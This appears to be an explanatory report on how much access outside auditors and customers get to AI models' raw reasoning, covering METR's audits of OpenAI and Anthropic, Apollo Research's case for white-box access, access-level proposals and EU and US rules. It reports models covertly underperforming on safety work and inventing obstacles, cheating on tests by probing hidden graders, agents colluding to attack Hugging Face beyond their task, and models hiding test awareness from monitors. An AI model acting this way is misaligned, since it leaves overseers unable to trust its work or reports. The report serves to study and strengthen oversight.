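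The decline has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, on some tests, OpenAI's November model was harder to monitor from its reasoning alone than GPT-6 Astra. Monitors that read both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular kinds of sabotage.

### A problem the reasoning mostly didn't show

In autumn 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites, gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). At most, the reasoning tended to contain a brief ethical doubt.

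OpenAI confirmed the problem by comparing Astra's results on matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria on the capability tasks and 10% on the safety tasks. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model might treat the safety tasks as questionable without openly refusing them.

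An outsider with ordinary paid access could have made that comparison without seeing any reasoning text. It takes many runs, a good idea of what to vary and a way to grade the results.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and answers as evidence

The table shows what each kind of material could tell the insurer about the flooded kitchen.

| Question | Raw reasoning | Summary | Answers and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
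| Did the agent open the plumber's report? | Probably | Perhaps | Yes, from the record of tool calls |
| Did it mistake a burst pipe for groundwater? | Usually, if it compared the documents in writing | Probably, because the mistake decided the claim | Only if the refusal gives the reason |
| Did the postcode count? | Clear if the text mentions it; otherwise almost no information | The same, with fewer mentions | Yes, after many runs with different postcodes |
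| How often does the agent refuse valid claims? | No | No | Yes, from a sample of claims that people have checked |

Raw reasoning is most useful for finding where a particular decision went wrong (the second row). It also helps readers decide what to test. If the insurer found a single mention of a postcode among hundreds of texts, it would know to run the comparison in the third row, which it might otherwise never have thought of.

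OpenAI's evaluations did not test summaries, so the value of summaries as evidence is partly guesswork. Summarizing adds a step at which information can be lost. Suppose the reasoning mentions a deciding fact 25% of the time, the summarizer keeps such a mention 60% of the time, and the reader notices it 90% of the time. The reader then finds the fact in 13.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% from the raw text. The 60% is invented, and the real figure surely depends on the fact. A summarizer would nearly always keep a groundwater exclusion that decided the claim, but it would tend to remove a passing remark about a postcode. A summary of only five headings would omit both.

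A good summarizer could make raw reasoning easier to follow when it is hard to read, as R1-Zero's was, provided the summarizer can interpret the text better than the reader can.

A developer could let outsiders measure what its summarizer drops without revealing all of the model's reasoning. It could give a trusted reader 1,000 raw chains of thought and their summaries. If 200 of the raw texts contained a relevant fact and the summaries kept 160 of those facts, the reader could estimate that the summarizer keeps about 80% of them, give or take six percentage points. Customers could then judge how much to infer when a summary doesn't mention such a fact. The developer would have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the summarizer.

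The value of access to raw reasoning also depends on the model. A reader could expect Claude 3.7 Sonnet or R1 to write out most of its reasoning on a hard task, but Astra may leave a larger share unwritten. Monitors that read only actions avoid this problem, and Mowshowitz notes that they did better with Astra than with earlier models. The insurance software company signed up for five years, and its developer will probably replace the model several times in that period. A right to read the reasoning could therefore lose much of its value, so the company should also ask for each new model's monitorability scores before switching to it.

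## What access do outside auditors get?

Some outside auditors can read raw reasoning that developers won't show to paying customers. The best documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the strongest models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally and read the chains of thought, according to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The tests were part of a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give customers a summary at most, so they evidently don't treat every outside reader as a competitor.

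### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

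| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared.

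METR doesn't say which findings came from the raw reasoning and which came from watching the model act. Both examples of cheating would probably be visible in the model's submissions and commands. The reasoning probably contributed most to the finding that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its test environment. Scores could not reveal this awareness, which matters because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

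The cheating partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported this fairly overt bad behavior and so would probably notice worse behavior too. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is sensible, but it means no result would clearly show METR that a model is safe. METR accepts that tests before release can't settle whether a model is safe, and says that settling it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

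### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation gives a clearer idea of what raw reasoning can add. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been leaving each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

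OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. Records of commands alone would have shown the attack, but the investigators would have had to guess the motive. The raw reasoning showed that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

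Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million, the whole set came to about 4 billion, which would take one person more than a century to read at 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and checked what they could. METR warns that these AI readers were often unreliable. Sol was also one of the models whose agents had used the message board, so it was partly reading transcripts of its own behavior.

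The length of the visit also mattered. OpenAI had planned for two days, during which the investigators worked with a selected set of about 285 transcripts. It invited them back twice and supplied most of the remaining transcripts for the last visit. Until then, they had mistaken "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning, for a stage in a project.

OpenAI let the investigators read a very large amount of raw reasoning but limited what else they could examine. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training. Shortly before, METR had argued for broader inquiries that would ask whether misbehavior could be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, The Decoder reported.

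### What Anthropic showed METR, and what it held back

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development, using information Anthropic gave them about training and research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they had measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

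The private material included a fuller version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the published version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that was still short of a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate but misleading, and only somebody with both versions could have found this out. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research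 group says*).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check the reasons for most of these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

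The second reason has some force, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

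Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, had meanwhile reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk that its models might act against people's intentions in important work. They read only Anthropic's internal version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This suggests that unpublished evidence won't always support the developer.

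Preparing for an audit can also turn up problems before an auditor reads anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

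### Why Apollo Research wants more than the reasoning

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the auditing organization AVERI argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that auditors need more than a model's raw reasoning. Their concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behavior. Anyone who can read a model's reasoning will know if it writes that it is probably in a test, but not if it notices without writing it down.

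Apollo and OpenAI measured the effect on o3, an OpenAI model:

1. They gave the model tests in which it could act covertly, and recorded how often it did so.
2. They removed the passages in its reasoning where it considered whether this was a test. The rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
3. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages into the reasoning. The rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

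An auditor's figure of 13.2% would have been about 45% too low if the model had no such suspicions in real use. To run the experiment, the auditor has to edit the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version, so read access is not enough. Anthropic's server ignores reasoning that a customer inserts, so an auditor would need special access to do this with Claude.

Apollo's evidence that models can notice a test without writing it down comes from Anthropic. Using tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being tested but didn't write this down 6.5% of the time. The model did write it down 0.8% of the time. If those figures are right, someone reading the reasoning would miss about eight cases for each one they found. The tools can make mistakes, but even a large error would leave the silent cases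 in the majority.

Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them just as well but been less likely to write that down. An auditor couldn't determine which by reading more of its raw reasoning.

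Apollo therefore wants auditors to get, at a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought;
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
- the ability to train the model further;
- the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it writes.

Apollo wants outside auditors to be able to use any method a developer has for making its model treat a test as real use. It also proposes a general rule that outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

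This kind of testing is Apollo's business, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. However, its main evidence comes from developers' own experiments, and Anthropic had no obvious interest in showing that its model hides what it notices. A stronger objection is that activations reveal much more than text. Apollo replies that auditors could work in isolated environments, but it doesn't work out the details.

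### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers, auditors and governments can describe access in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers, raw reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters switched on or off | Further training on the auditor's data, probabilities of each token | Full view of activations, control over how further training works |
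| Information | The model's standing instructions, an outline of the training topics, a list of safeguards | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the auditor's findings |

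Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning in the lowest level of access, "black-box", along with ordinary questions and answers, because the auditor still can't see inside the model. They think it helps an auditor distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. Their main objection to relying on it is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible questions.

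On this scale, METR had AL1 access to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with incident reports, which the scale doesn't cover. Apollo's minimum includes further training, which is part of AL2, and activations, which are fully available only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues thought in January that developers could already offer AL2 with little security risk. They knew of no outside auditor that had tried AL3 access on a closed model, but they knew only about publicly disclosed access, so there may have been private cases.

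How long auditors have access may matter as much as their level of access. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, a tester can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones, rerun a test that failed, or read through a large set of reasoning texts.

The lowest level also carries a risk that letting an auditor read reasoning text does not. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and with internet access, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests.

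### What the rules require

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't explain what access each would involve. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

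Charnock and colleagues read Measure 3.5 of the Code as requiring developers to give outside evaluators the chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. That measure covers monitoring after a model's release, but they infer that developers probably have to give the same access for a full assessment before release, since the risks and costs of providing it would be similar.

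It is less clear whether Appendix 3.4 covers outside evaluators. Apollo Research reads it as listing the chain of thought, and where appropriate the activations, as part of adequate access for a developer's own testers. Apollo asks for official guidance on what outside evaluators should get under Appendix 3.5. Charnock and colleagues use Appendix 3.4 to work out what outsiders are owed as well. If Apollo is right, a signatory could give its own staff the chain of thought before release, give an outside evaluator less, and still claim that the outsider's access was appropriate.

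The American arrangements are newer and voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) dates from September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

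An auditor of internal controls may need different evidence from a tester like METR. To check whether a company monitors its agents properly, an auditor would want to know who can switch the monitoring off, how many alerts staff follow up, and what happened in past incidents. Raw reasoning would help the auditor review past incidents, and also alerts if the monitors read reasoning. Some of this work has begun. According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a joint team from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both groups found new vulnerabilities.

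### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

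The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

In the AP's reporting, neither side linked the dismissals to the disclosure of reasoning, although Korbak and Balesni were listed first on the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep reasoning monitorable. OpenAI had also been giving METR raw reasoning for months, and METR and Redwood published their study of its monitoring two weeks after the announcement.

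OpenAI's position isn't unreasonable in principle, because a company that shares secrets with an auditor needs rules about which employee sends what, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. But outsiders don't know which information was involved or what the rules said, so they can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz counts the dismissals among the signs of deep cultural problems at OpenAI, though he describes the company as "feeling forced" to act.

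The dispute matters to auditors whoever is right. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the data together. If employees become afraid of saying too much, auditors will find it harder to learn which questions to ask, even if they have every transcript.

### Auditing without giving away secrets

Developers have mostly protected their secrets by controlling what METR publishes rather than restricting what it sees. The terms have varied between projects.

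| METR's work in 2026 | The developer's power over publication | What the developer removed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four developers, February to March | Approve any non-public evidence | Nothing else important, except where METR noted it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve the whole post | No conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident, August | Redact anything non-public | All but 30 raw quotations from the reasoning, and some figures |
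| Misalignment review of Anthropic, October | Redact any part, or veto publication | Nothing |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Confidentiality terms are the simplest protection. In June METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was only checking for secrets, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In the October review, Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing, but if it had used the veto, the public might never have heard of the review.

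A better arrangement lets the developer redact facts but also lets the auditor describe what is missing. In its November work, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also read a version that included material left out of the public one, and judged whether the omissions were justified. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the material they can't see.

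Auditors can also leak developers' secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Since METR works with at least four competing developers, a serious breach could expose secrets from all of them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator might accidentally pass on know-how while working for another company. They suggest accounts that expire and logs of what each auditor opens, which would help protect files but wouldn't stop auditors from passing on what they remember.

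Reading on the developer's premises reduces the risk of a leak because the text stays there, but the developer chooses the texts and sets the time. In August, METR checked OpenAI's selection by taking 100 random messages that agents had posted and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check requires a second record to compare with the transcripts, and it can miss small gaps. If a developer had withheld the transcripts behind 2% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain none of those messages about 13% of the time.

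The third method is to publish conclusions without the texts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 of them for intellectual property reasons, and METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. A hundred short quotations would be useless for training a rival model, so OpenAI was presumably worried about what they might reveal about its models or systems. Paraphrases give readers most of the meaning but are weaker evidence, because readers can't check whether an ambiguous sentence supports METR's interpretation. METR also found some passages hard to interpret.

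Technical tools might eventually reduce the need for trust. An auditor could run tests on the developer's model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, without either side seeing the other's secrets. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools are still too slow for very large computations, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. These tools also wouldn't help with interviews or with interpreting a strange passage of reasoning.

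All these methods leave the auditor dependent on the developer's goodwill. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. But it admits that, while writing about the Hugging Face incident, it was aware that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

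Developers could reduce this pressure by promising access in advance instead of negotiating it after each incident. Anthropic has moved in that direction by committing to take in "embedded" outside evaluators, and METR expects its future work there to have different terms. A developer could also let a second auditor, perhaps a government institute, read the same redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. That would take staff time and create another possible source of leaks. But where the evidence has several plausible interpretations, as METR said of Anthropic's, a second independent reading would show how much the conclusion depends on the auditor.
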